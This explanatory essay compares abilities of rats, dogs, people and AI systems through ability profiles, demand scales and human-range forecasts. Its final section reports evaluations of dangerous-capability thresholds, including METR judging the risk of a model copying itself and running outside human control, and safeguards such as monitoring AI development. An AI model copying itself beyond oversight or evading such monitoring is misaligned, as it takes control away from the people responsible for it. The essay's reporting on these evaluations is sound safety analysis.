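An ability profile gives a separate score for each ability instead of one total. A farmer choosing between a dog and a robot to guard sheep needs these separate scores to give more weight to noticing wolves than to crossing mud.

A profile for rats, dogs, people and machines should contain only abilities that researchers can test in all four, which rules out anything that needs language. Each ability also needs a unit that means the same thing for every subject, such as hours or steps. Finally, the abilities should be able to vary separately, since otherwise one test would be enough for both. Animals' scores on different tasks correlate only weakly, which suggests that abilities often do vary separately.

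### Ten abilities

The ten abilities in this table meet those conditions reasonably well, though someone else might sensibly split or merge a few of them.

| Ability | Task | Unit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed on new tasks | Find out which unfamiliar action brings a reward | Trials needed to reach a fixed success rate | Earlier experience has no common unit |
| Retention | Radial maze with a delay after forced visits | Hours until the score falls halfway to chance | A machine may simply save a file |
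| Working memory | Odour span, or the same task with pictures or symbols | Number of items | The interface may set a machine's limit |
| Navigation | Reach a known goal after the usual route closes | Extra distance compared with the shortest route | Senses and bodies differ |
| Inhibition and rule reversal | Transparent cylinder; repeated reversals | Errors before the subject changes its behaviour | Hunger and strong habits add errors |
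| Physical and causal prediction | Choose which support to remove so that food falls within reach | Number of interacting objects in the hardest problem solved | The subject may learn what the right choice looks like |
| Social inference | Follow the one of two helpers who saw where the food went | Number of moves of the food the subject can track from a helper's point of view | Each species reads its own kind best |
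| Planning length | Puzzle in which only the last step brings a reward | Number of steps | A habit learned step by step looks like a plan |
| Transfer | Matching to sample with new items | Share of the original training trials saved | "New" items may look familiar |
| Knowing what one does not know | Take a test, or decline it for a small, certain reward | Gain in success when the subject may decline | The subject may learn which tests to avoid from past failures |

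Retention provides an example of such a unit. The rats in Tanaka and Taniuchi's maze chose correctly about 88 per cent of the time after an hour and 71 per cent after 24 hours. If a rat that remembers nothing gets 50 per cent, the halfway point between chance and a perfect score is 75 per cent. The rats fell below that point after 11 to 19 hours, depending on the curve drawn between the two measurements. That figure applies only to well-trained rats working for that reward, but a researcher could compare it directly with a dog's figure from the same procedure.

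Retention and working memory need separate scores because dogs seem to remember dozens of odours within a session much better than they remember places in a maze. Learning speed and transfer should also be scored separately, because an animal may quickly memorise the displays in a matching task, but that doesn't help it when the shapes change.

Inhibition and rule reversal may be separate abilities, as waiting for a reward and passing the cylinder task seem to be in parrots. An animal could perhaps stop itself from reaching and still be slow to switch to a new rule.

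The last ability in the table matters in LeCun's example of the falling pen. A subject that understands that the direction is unpredictable should take a small, certain reward instead of betting on a direction. A subject that always bets will lose more often, even if it knows just as well that the pen will fall.

The table leaves out eyesight, hearing and movement because they affect performance in most of these tests but aren't the abilities being measured. Researchers still need control tasks for them. For example, before concluding that a robot can't remember which arms of a maze it has visited, a researcher should check that it can see the doors and roll through them.

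### Demand and ability on the same scale

A score means little unless we know how hard the test was. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that she will clear a lower bar and fail at three metres. Knowing only that she has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts doesn't let us predict either result, because we don't know how high the bar was.

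The height of the bar corresponds to the demand level of a task, which is how much of a given ability the task requires. Most abilities have no sharp limit like the athlete's, so researchers usually assume that success becomes gradually more likely as ability exceeds demand. A simple version is the logistic curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of one:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand))).

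A subject whose ability equals the demand succeeds 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if its ability is one level above the demand, and to 88% if it is two levels above.

Suppose that a delivery robot has an ability of 4 in navigation and 1 in social inference. A delivery in a crowded hospital demands 2 in navigation and 3 in social inference, because the robot has to guess which way people are about to walk. The curve gives

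navigation: 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 2))) = 0.88

social inference: 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 3))) = 0.12.

If the delivery requires both and the two kinds of failure are independent, the robot succeeds with probability 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. Averaging the abilities and the demands first would give 2.5 for each, and a predicted success rate of 0.50.

The mistake gets worse if engineers improve only the navigation. Raising it from 4 to 10 brings the average ability to 5.5, and the prediction from averages rises to 0.95. The robot's real chance is still 0.12 because its ability to understand people has not improved.

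Multiplying is wrong too if one ability can make up for another. A robot that could finish the delivery either by finding an empty corridor or by reading the crowd would succeed almost 90 per cent of the time. So a tester has to know both how much of each ability the task demands and how the abilities combine in it.

### Eighteen scales for language models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used this approach to test 15 language models. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in April 2026.

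They wrote 18 rubrics, which are instructions for rating how much a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For instance, someone who gets 98 per cent of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only 82 per cent of the time, but ten sums don't require better arithmetic than one. A nineteenth measure is how hard the answer is to guess.

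Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (5 or more). As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about a tenth as many people to be able to answer a question with each extra level, so that one person in a hundred could handle level 3 and one in a thousand level 4. Not all of their examples fit this rule. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be level 4 in modelling other minds, although most children can do it by about the age of five.

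Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings, so the study used a language model, GPT-4o. For each rating, GPT-4o read the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number. Five people who co-wrote the study also rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. This doesn't show that people outside the study would read the rubrics the same way.

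To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by their demand on that scale. At each level they keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher, so that the ability being measured is likely to be what limits the model. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is the demand level at which the curve passes 50 per cent. The language model Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

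The model answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. If a tester put 500 copies of every level-5 question into the test, that percentage would fall below 40, but the model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas in factor analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding new models can change the scores of old ones. This independence is useful for comparing machines with animals, since no natural population contains both.

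The profiles differed in ways that a total would not show. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and answering questions about other minds. The finding about other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

The ratings also showed that some well-known tests have poor construct validity. One set of civil-service examination questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also demands a good deal of nearly every other ability. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, says that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on another because the second is more demanding. People who disagree about whether language models can reason may sometimes just be looking at different tests.

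### How well the ratings predict success

If the ratings capture what makes a question hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict each model's success from the 19 numbers and compared it with two programs that used the question's text. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

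| Basis of the prediction | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averages of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on questions from familiar tasks, but they predict better on benchmarks that the program has never seen, where a prediction is most useful. Microsoft describes the result as about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the predictions were right.

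Good prediction doesn't prove that the scales measure the abilities they are named after. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks using only three features that aren't abilities: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard the answer is to guess. The 16 ratings of ability and knowledge reached 0.83 without those features, so the ratings add information, but less than a reader would infer from the headline figure.

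Six well-chosen ratings did almost as well on new benchmarks as all 19 (0.74 against 0.75). The most useful rating was how much a question requires the subject to know the limits of its own knowledge. This is encouraging for animal research, where testing 18 abilities would take years, but the six ratings that work best for exam questions may not be the best ones for mazes.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from a formula like the one for the delivery robot. They applied the logistic curve to each ability and demand, then combined the results in three ways, from something close to multiplying to a plain average. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.76 for all three. Exam questions that are demanding in one way are often demanding in others, so the methods tend to give similar predictions for them. The choice of method may still matter for the robot, because the hospital delivery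 is easy in one way and hard in another.

For animals, the larger problem is that all the questions are text and, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the rubrics don't fully cover navigation. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists 63 tasks, and only one, with 34 questions, is named "spatial". The battery also has few questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest model tested on it was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Current models would be near or beyond the top of many of the scales. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

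### Working out abilities from failures

A rat or robot that doesn't reach its food may have failed to see it, remember it or find its way to it. We need a pattern of failures to tell which. If a robot finds large pieces of food at the far end of the arena but misses small ones nearby, its problem is probably eyesight rather than navigation.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a statistical method. Researchers first write down how they think abilities and demands combine to produce success, in what the paper calls a measurement layout. A computer then estimates the abilities that would make the subject's successes and failures most likely, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The method works with the results of a single subject, which suits animal research because studies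 often have few subjects.

The layout was tested on 68 programs from the 2019 Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple tasks of fetching food. A task demanded more navigation ability if the food was farther away or started behind the agent, and more visual ability if the food was smaller. For each ability, the layout passed the difference between the agent's ability and the task's demand through a logistic curve. It then multiplied the two results, because an agent has to both see the food and steer to it. It also allowed for random failures and for a preference for turning left or right.

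An agent called Juohmaru succeeded in 54 per cent of the tasks. The method estimated its navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, and its vision at 0.92 on a scale up to 1.9. Juohmaru did worse when food was smaller, farther away or behind it. Another agent, sparklemotion, succeeded in 36 per cent of the tasks, but its failures weren't closely related to the tasks' demands. The method estimated that it had low abilities and failed more often at random. A tester could therefore predict Juohmaru's result on a new task with more confidence. For agents that succeeded between 20 and 70 per cent of the time, the inferred abilities predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's average success rate did.

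Nobody knew the true abilities of these agents, so Burden and colleagues ran a second test using imaginary agents whose abilities were known. They split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a test of object permanence, and the other tried to work out what each agent was like from the results alone. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly, and was especially good at recognising those that understood hidden objects but had one weakness, such as poor memory.

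The measurement layouts wrongly attributed object permanence to the agents that the first team called fraudsters, which used tricks such as going to where the food was last visible. Researchers made much the same mistake with dogs that chose whichever box was next to the container. A measurement layout can distinguish only between the explanations its designers included.

One imaginary agent understood hidden objects when they were under cups but usually failed otherwise. The layout couldn't represent this pattern, so its estimates indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms. This was a reasonable inference because only the cup tasks tested object permanence without platforms. Adding a few cup tasks with platforms might have corrected it, but better mathematics wouldn't have.

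### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used ability profiles to ask which office tasks AI systems are suited to. Their list of 18 capabilities resembles the ten above more than the General Scales do. It covers memory, control of one's own behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social abilities, and leaves out specialist knowledge. It includes working memory, which Zhou and colleagues considered not very informative about AI systems.

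Working memory is worth measuring in machines, but it should be reported for the model and its interface together. A language model can look back at every word of a long document, so counting how many items it remembers may measure little more than the size of its input. But a model that sees only its last five turns in a maze has to decide what to write in its notes, which it can do well or badly.

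Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems using the same kind of rating and testing as the General Scales. To find out what jobs required, they asked 410 people in six fields how important each capability was to their work, because rating the demand of every task would have taken employees too long. The systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, and the different fields needed much the same core capabilities.

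An ability's importance to a job can differ from the level the job demands. A night guard may rarely have to judge whether a stranger is lying, but may need a lot of that ability when it happens. Suppose memory has a weight of 0.8 in a job and social inference has 0.2, and the job demands level 2 in both. A system with abilities of 5 and 0 gets a weighted score of 4, while one with 3 and 3 gets only 3. If the job needs both abilities, the logistic curve implies that the first system would succeed about 11 per cent of the time and the second about 53 per cent. Prunty and colleagues recognise that their scores don't measure whether a system meets a required level, and recommend using them only to choose where to run a trial.

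### Linking rats and machines through shared tasks

Scores for rats and language models are hard to compare because the two rarely take the same tests. Rats can't take written exams, and few language models have run a physical maze. School examiners have a similar problem when two groups of pupils take different papers, and they often solve it by putting some of the same questions in both. If one group does better on the shared questions, the examiners can adjust for this and put all the other questions on a common scale.

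The same method could link rats to machines through a few tasks that both can do. People could also link them, since they can take the same maze tests as rats and the same written tests as language models. But a shared task works only if it relates to the ability being measured in the same way in every group, so that a rat and a machine with equal ability have the same chance of success. This condition is called measurement invariance.

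In this invented example, rats and two machines visit some arms of a radial maze and then return after a delay. The figures are success rates.

| Delay | Rats | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Long | 27% | 12% | 50% |

The logistic curve places machine A one level below the rats on every row, so it doesn't matter which delay links them. Machine B is one level below the rats after the short delay, equal to them after the medium one and one level above them after the long one. Machine B presumably saves a list of the arms it has visited and fails for some other reason, such as mistaking one door for another. A longer delay demands more memory from a rat but not from machine B, so no row compares their memory fairly.

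Machine A's results look much better, but they don't prove that the tasks are invariant. If its camera were so poor that every version of the maze was one level harder for it, the table would look the same even if the machine's memory were as good as a rat's. Statistics can't detect an unfairness that affects every shared task equally. To check for this, the researcher would need a control task with the same doors and movements but nothing to remember, such as going to whichever arm has a light on.

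This is why the text version of the Morris water maze can't serve as a common test for rats and language models. It has the same name as the rats' task, but its platform is visible, so it requires almost no memory from the model.

People are an imperfect common reference for comparing animals with machines, for the same reason. Suppose a woman remembers places about as well as a rat and facts about as well as a language model. We can use her to compare the rat with the model only if remembering places and remembering facts are the same ability, and it is probably wiser to score them separately.

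### Scales made by people

One objection to the General Scales is that a language model rates the questions that other language models answer. Prunty and colleagues reply that the model doing the rating isn't the one being tested, and that it only applies rules written by human experts. This partly answers the objection, but related models may share blind spots. GPT-4o might rate a question as easy because it doesn't notice the catch, and the tested model might then fail for the same reason.

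Mistakes of that kind would at least show up as bad predictions. A separate group, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), also found the ratings useful. In *Scales++*, they used 16 of the scales to pick a small but varied sample of questions from a large collection of benchmarks. They could predict a model's full score from 0.25 per cent of the questions, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Careful selection would help even more with animals, because a rat gets tired or full after a few trials. Their result doesn't show that the scales are named correctly, though, because a sample can be usefully varied whatever the differences are called.

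Human authorship is a more serious problem for comparing species. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects its makers' culture, and say they wanted theirs to be understandable to people. Their levels also depend on how many people can do a task. If nearly everyone can find the way back to a room they have just left, that task is level 1 at most, which leaves little room below it to distinguish a rat from a dog.

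A scale like this does not work for abilities that people lack. Bats find insects in the dark by echolocation, calling and listening to the echoes. Almost no person could catch a moth this way, so the task would rank at the top of a human scale, although it is routine for a bat. Measuring in a physical unit avoids this problem. For example, a researcher could measure the thinnest wire a bat can avoid in complete darkness, and give the same test to a robot with sonar.

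Whether echolocation belongs on the list depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a test of how well a subject finds its way, echolocation is one more sense, like a dog's sense of smell, and the tester should let each subject use the senses it has. Echolocation needs its own score if the aim is to find out which system can inspect a dark tunnel. Most people and all ordinary language models would then rightly score close to zero, because they lack the ability.

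A drawback of physical units is that nobody can say whether 15 hours of retention is more than a working memory of 30 items. Zhou and colleagues designed their levels partly to allow such comparisons. But predicting success on a task requires only that each ability be measured in the same unit as the matching demand. Doctors similarly record height in centimetres and blood pressure in millimetres of mercury without needing to compare the two.

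## Do animal levels predict how fast machines will pass human ability?

People also use claims about animal levels to make forecasts. If machines need decades to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level, and any two people are much closer in intelligence than a mouse and a chimpanzee, then a machine that matches the least able person should soon overtake the most able one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this argument.

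### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, that intelligence seems in everyday life to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because people deal socially only with other people. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, followed by the village idiot and Einstein close together, still near the left end, and it continues far to the right. He put the last two so close together because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. When he showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

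The essay is mostly about how much room there is above Einstein, and it gives no timetable. Bostrom gave a rough one in his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published the relevant passage. In his account, AI reaches mouse level after many years of hard work, meaning that it can navigate cluttered environments as well as a mouse can. It takes many more years to reach chimpanzee level, and more years still to reach the level of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later", AI is beyond Ed Witten, a leading theoretical physicist.

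This forecast follows only if the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a chimpanzee is much larger than the gap between two people, larger gaps take engineers longer to close, and machines reach the levels in roughly the order Bostrom gives.

### How large are the gaps?

In his 2017 essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to measure the gaps using the encephalization quotient, which is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. A chimpanzee scores five times as high as a mouse, while a human scores only three times as high as a chimpanzee, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger when measured as a ratio. When measured by subtraction, the gap between chimpanzee and human is larger, at 5 points compared with 2. Alexander didn't know which method to use, and the quotient itself provides no basis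 for choosing.

A better measure than brain size would have the same problem unless it formed an interval scale, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in intelligence. Suppose Einstein's work was worth a thousand times as much as an ordinary physicist's. One person could say he was slightly more intelligent and that success in physics is extremely sensitive to intelligence. Another could say he was vastly more intelligent and that success is proportional to intelligence. They agree about everything Einstein did, but because they use different units, they disagree about how far he was from the village idiot.

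The animal evidence gives at most a partial ranking, in which great apes are above lemurs but rats and dogs have no clear order. Such a ranking provides no units for measuring how far apart the species are.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests measuring a level of intelligence by how hard it is to build a machine that reaches it. That would make the claim meaningful, since years of engineering work can be added and compared. But nobody can work out how many years a level would take by studying a brain or a maze score. Someone has to build the machines first, or give a reason to expect that similar brains take similar amounts of work to build.

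### Rocket cars and harmful mutations

Yudkowsky's reason was that human brains share a design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that an engineer can learn almost nothing from this. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car in the yard may be a fast car with a broken fuel tank, which its owner can repair in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a car from scratch still has to do that work, so reaching two miles an hour doesn't mean their car will soon be as fast as the best one in the yard.

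Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines became more intelligent than dead humans long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that they would soon surpass living humans.

She also explains why people would differ widely in intelligence however hard intelligence is to design. Suppose that each child has U new harmful mutations on average, and that natural selection removes a fraction s of the existing ones in every generation. The average number per person, n, stops changing when gains equal losses:

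U = s × n, so n = U/s.

With one new mutation per child and 1 per cent of mutations removed per generation, each person would have about 100. If the mutations occur independently, most people would have between 80 and 120, and those with 80 would tend to think better than those with 120. These numbers are invented, but neither the mutation rate nor the removal rate measures how hard it is to build a working brain. Grace allows that the spread in ability among people would be informative if the damage from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of making a small improvement.

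Everyone's legs and lungs have much the same design, yet AI Impacts notes that the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

Grace's argument removes one reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that they will cross it slowly. A commenter on her post suggested that computers, too, might quickly become better versions of one design. She replied that this would be strange, because the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, so there is unlikely to be a good design that exists only in broken copies. Her answer was reasonable in 2015, but it is weaker now that a change of harness has raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 so much. Like the car with the broken fuel tank, the model already had part of this ability but needed better support to use it.

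### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has collected dates for when machines crossed the range of human ability at several tasks. The best documented is chess, where strength is measured by Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about 800, a beginner's rating, in 1957. A program first passed the best human rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 against Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. AI Impacts acknowledges that the sources for the 1950s are poor, but an error of a few years would hardly matter over half a century.

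Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) takes 2017 as the year they finished crossing the human range. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which the subject has five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five untrained volunteers had a median error rate of 19 per cent, and the better of two trained annotators had 5.1 per cent. A neural network beat the volunteers' median in 2012, with 15.3 per cent, and another beat the better annotator in 2015, with about 4.5 per cent.

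| Task | From first attempt to beginner | From beginner to best human | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Go | Less than 19 years | More than 30 years | Before 1987–2017 |
| Image recognition | More than 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

AI Impacts (2020) also reports that programs for the computer game StarCraft took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. Checkers programs took about forty years to go from respectable amateur to world class.

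If Bostrom's picture held for these tasks, the numbers in the second column would be large and those in the third small. Only image recognition fits this pattern, and its human range is probably too narrow. Nobody classifies photographs for a living the way grandmasters play chess, and a world champion at it, had there been one, might have been much better than the annotator.

How fast machines appear to cross the human range also depends on the starting point chosen. Alexander had once used Go as evidence for sudden progress. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Those six months were the last part of more than thirty years of improvement in Go programs.

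### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander concluded from Grace's figures that something was wrong with the idea of a short human range, and he tried out several explanations. In one, humans are so far beyond other animals that a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still more intelligent than a chimpanzee. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse has 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reaches the chimpanzee in five years gains four points a year. At that rate, it needs another seven and a half years to reach the village idiot and 37.5 more to reach Einstein. If the village idiot scored 190 instead, getting from there to Einstein would take only two and a half years, so the forecast depends heavily on a score that nobody knows how to measure.

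Alexander also suggests that people may play chess very inefficiently. He compares the brain to a powerful computer that has been locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. A child who needs a calculator has to build one out of blocks, and it is extremely slow. Brains may have evolved for seeing, climbing and throwing, so that most people can use only a little of their brainpower for chess and a few can use much more. This would explain why ability varies widely in chess but only narrowly in older skills. Alexander offers self-driving cars as a counterexample. Driving relies on sight and movement, yet in 2017 the cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

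Alexander also considered that a machine might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average inside the human range. A self-driving car reacts faster than any driver but may still respond wrongly to an animal on the road. Alexander found it surprising that the average should fall in the human range so often. A commenter on his essay gave a good explanation: people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, so there are none in adding up spreadsheets. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games and that it had not looked into arithmetic, where computers surpassed everyone almost immediately. A fair sample of tasks might therefore include more cases than the table does of machines passing quickly through the human range.

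### From 5 to 97.6 per cent in fourteen months

Scores have risen sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

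The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, after a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong in 2025. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and the best model of 2025 had lost a mark for each one, which is very unlikely, its true score would have been about 47 per cent, so most of the rise must be real.

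But this climb took place near the top of the human range, and perhaps beyond it, rather than across the whole range. An ordinary person would score zero on Tier 4, as would most people with a mathematics degree, so a model that solves 5 per cent is already far above the bottom of that range.

Percentages on one test also exaggerate how far a model has moved. A chess player who goes from winning 5 per cent of the points against a fixed opponent to winning 97.6 per cent has gained about 1,150 Elo points, which is only a little over half the distance between the beginner's 800 and Kasparov's 2851. If the problems in a test are all about equally hard, a fairly small gain in ability can take a model from solving few of them to solving most of them.

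FrontierMath shows that progress on very difficult problems can be extremely quick, so we can't expect every skill to take decades, as chess did. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 also suggests this. We can't tell from either result how long a model will take to match people at a skill such as caring for a patient or repairing a roof. Broader measures, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, cover more kinds of task, but only those that their makers chose.

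### Skills in the wrong order

Language models did not reach the levels on Bostrom's line in order. They could write essays and pass the bar exam before any of them could match the rodent scores on text mazes. Bostrom put mouse level first, but his example of it, getting around a cluttered environment, has turned out to be one of the last abilities for machines to acquire. It is still hard for a robot in an unfamiliar house.

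The order makes sense because these models train on human writing, which contains a lot of law and programming but very little about keeping one's balance on a beam, which nobody needs to write down. Alexander's locked computer suggests another reason. If people do mathematics with improvised machinery and walk with machinery that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, mathematics could be easier to match.

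A defender of Bostrom can reply that he was describing general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he notes that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar and calculators are better at arithmetic. On this reading, machines that write essays and pass exams haven't thereby reached the level of the village idiot, so they haven't started crossing the human range. This may be right, but it makes the forecast very hard to check, because someone has to decide when an uneven set of abilities adds up to a village idiot. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a machine whose strengths made up for its weaknesses could pass the human level on a single scale without resembling a person.

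In a 2025 post on X, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, and suggested that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. If so, AI has already spent two years crossing that distance, which is much longer than a few moments but much shorter than the 49 years it took in chess.

### The case for a fast crossing, and the case against

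The strongest reason to expect rapid progress is that AI systems may speed up AI research, and this reason does not depend on comparisons with animals. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky says the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves by using its ability for research.

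A small difference in that return greatly changes how long progress takes. Suppose ten improvements are needed and the first takes a year. If each takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, because better systems do the research faster, all ten take about four and a half years. If each takes 120 per cent as long, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the researchers get better, they take about 26 years. AI Impacts accepts that its historical record is less informative about the first case, because chess programs did not help write their successors.

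Machines also have advantages that a scale from mouse to Einstein doesn't measure. A forum post called *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions the common analogy that AI will be to people as people are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them, so greater intelligence doesn't generally bring control over other species. Several commenters attribute human dominance to the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. That weakens the analogy as evidence of a huge gap in individual intelligence, but it may make fast progress more likely, because machines are very good at passing on knowledge. One commenter points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while a trained AI system might copy itself in seconds or minutes.

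The strongest argument against machines passing human ability quickly is that most jobs, including AI research, need many abilities, and the slowest one delays the rest. Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine spent writing code and one spent waiting for experiments to finish. A system that writes code instantly makes the project ten times as fast. If waiting takes five of the ten months, the same system only doubles the speed. Ability in mathematics could then go far beyond the human range while research as a whole sped up only modestly. To predict how much research will speed up, a forecaster needs to know how researchers' time divides between work machines can already do and work they can't.

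## What should be measured before a new system is deployed?

A company with a new system has to decide fairly soon whether to release it, and comparing the system to an animal is of little use for that decision. Suppose a program gets lost in buildings where a dog would find its way, but finds security holes in software faster than any person. The program is below dog level in navigation, but that is not evidence that it would be safe to connect to the internet.

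The danger also depends on what the company lets the program do. A program that can only suggest repairs to the company's own engineers may be quite safe, but the same program could do great harm if it had the passwords to a hospital's computers.

Prunty and colleagues point out that employers look for differences in skill and personality because they assume every adult candidate can perceive, reason and communicate. An AI system may lack one of these basic abilities, so its buyer may give it a task that requires an ability nobody thought to check.

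A single level can mislead even within one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the company's coding agents, working on research tasks without human help, succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35 per cent at launching the training, and 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

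The leading developers set thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up the development of better AI). A model can therefore reach one threshold while still far from the others.

A judgement about such a threshold usually needs more than a test score. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated how long a software task the model could handle. It also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's architecture, its training incentives or its means of acting on the world, and found no changes that mattered for risk. METR then judged that the improvement posed a low risk of the model automating AI research, or of it copying itself and continuing to run outside human control.

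Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when its models speed up its work enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have two safeguards in place by that point: making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.) In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to check.

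According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, its published account of that model's abilities and risks. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

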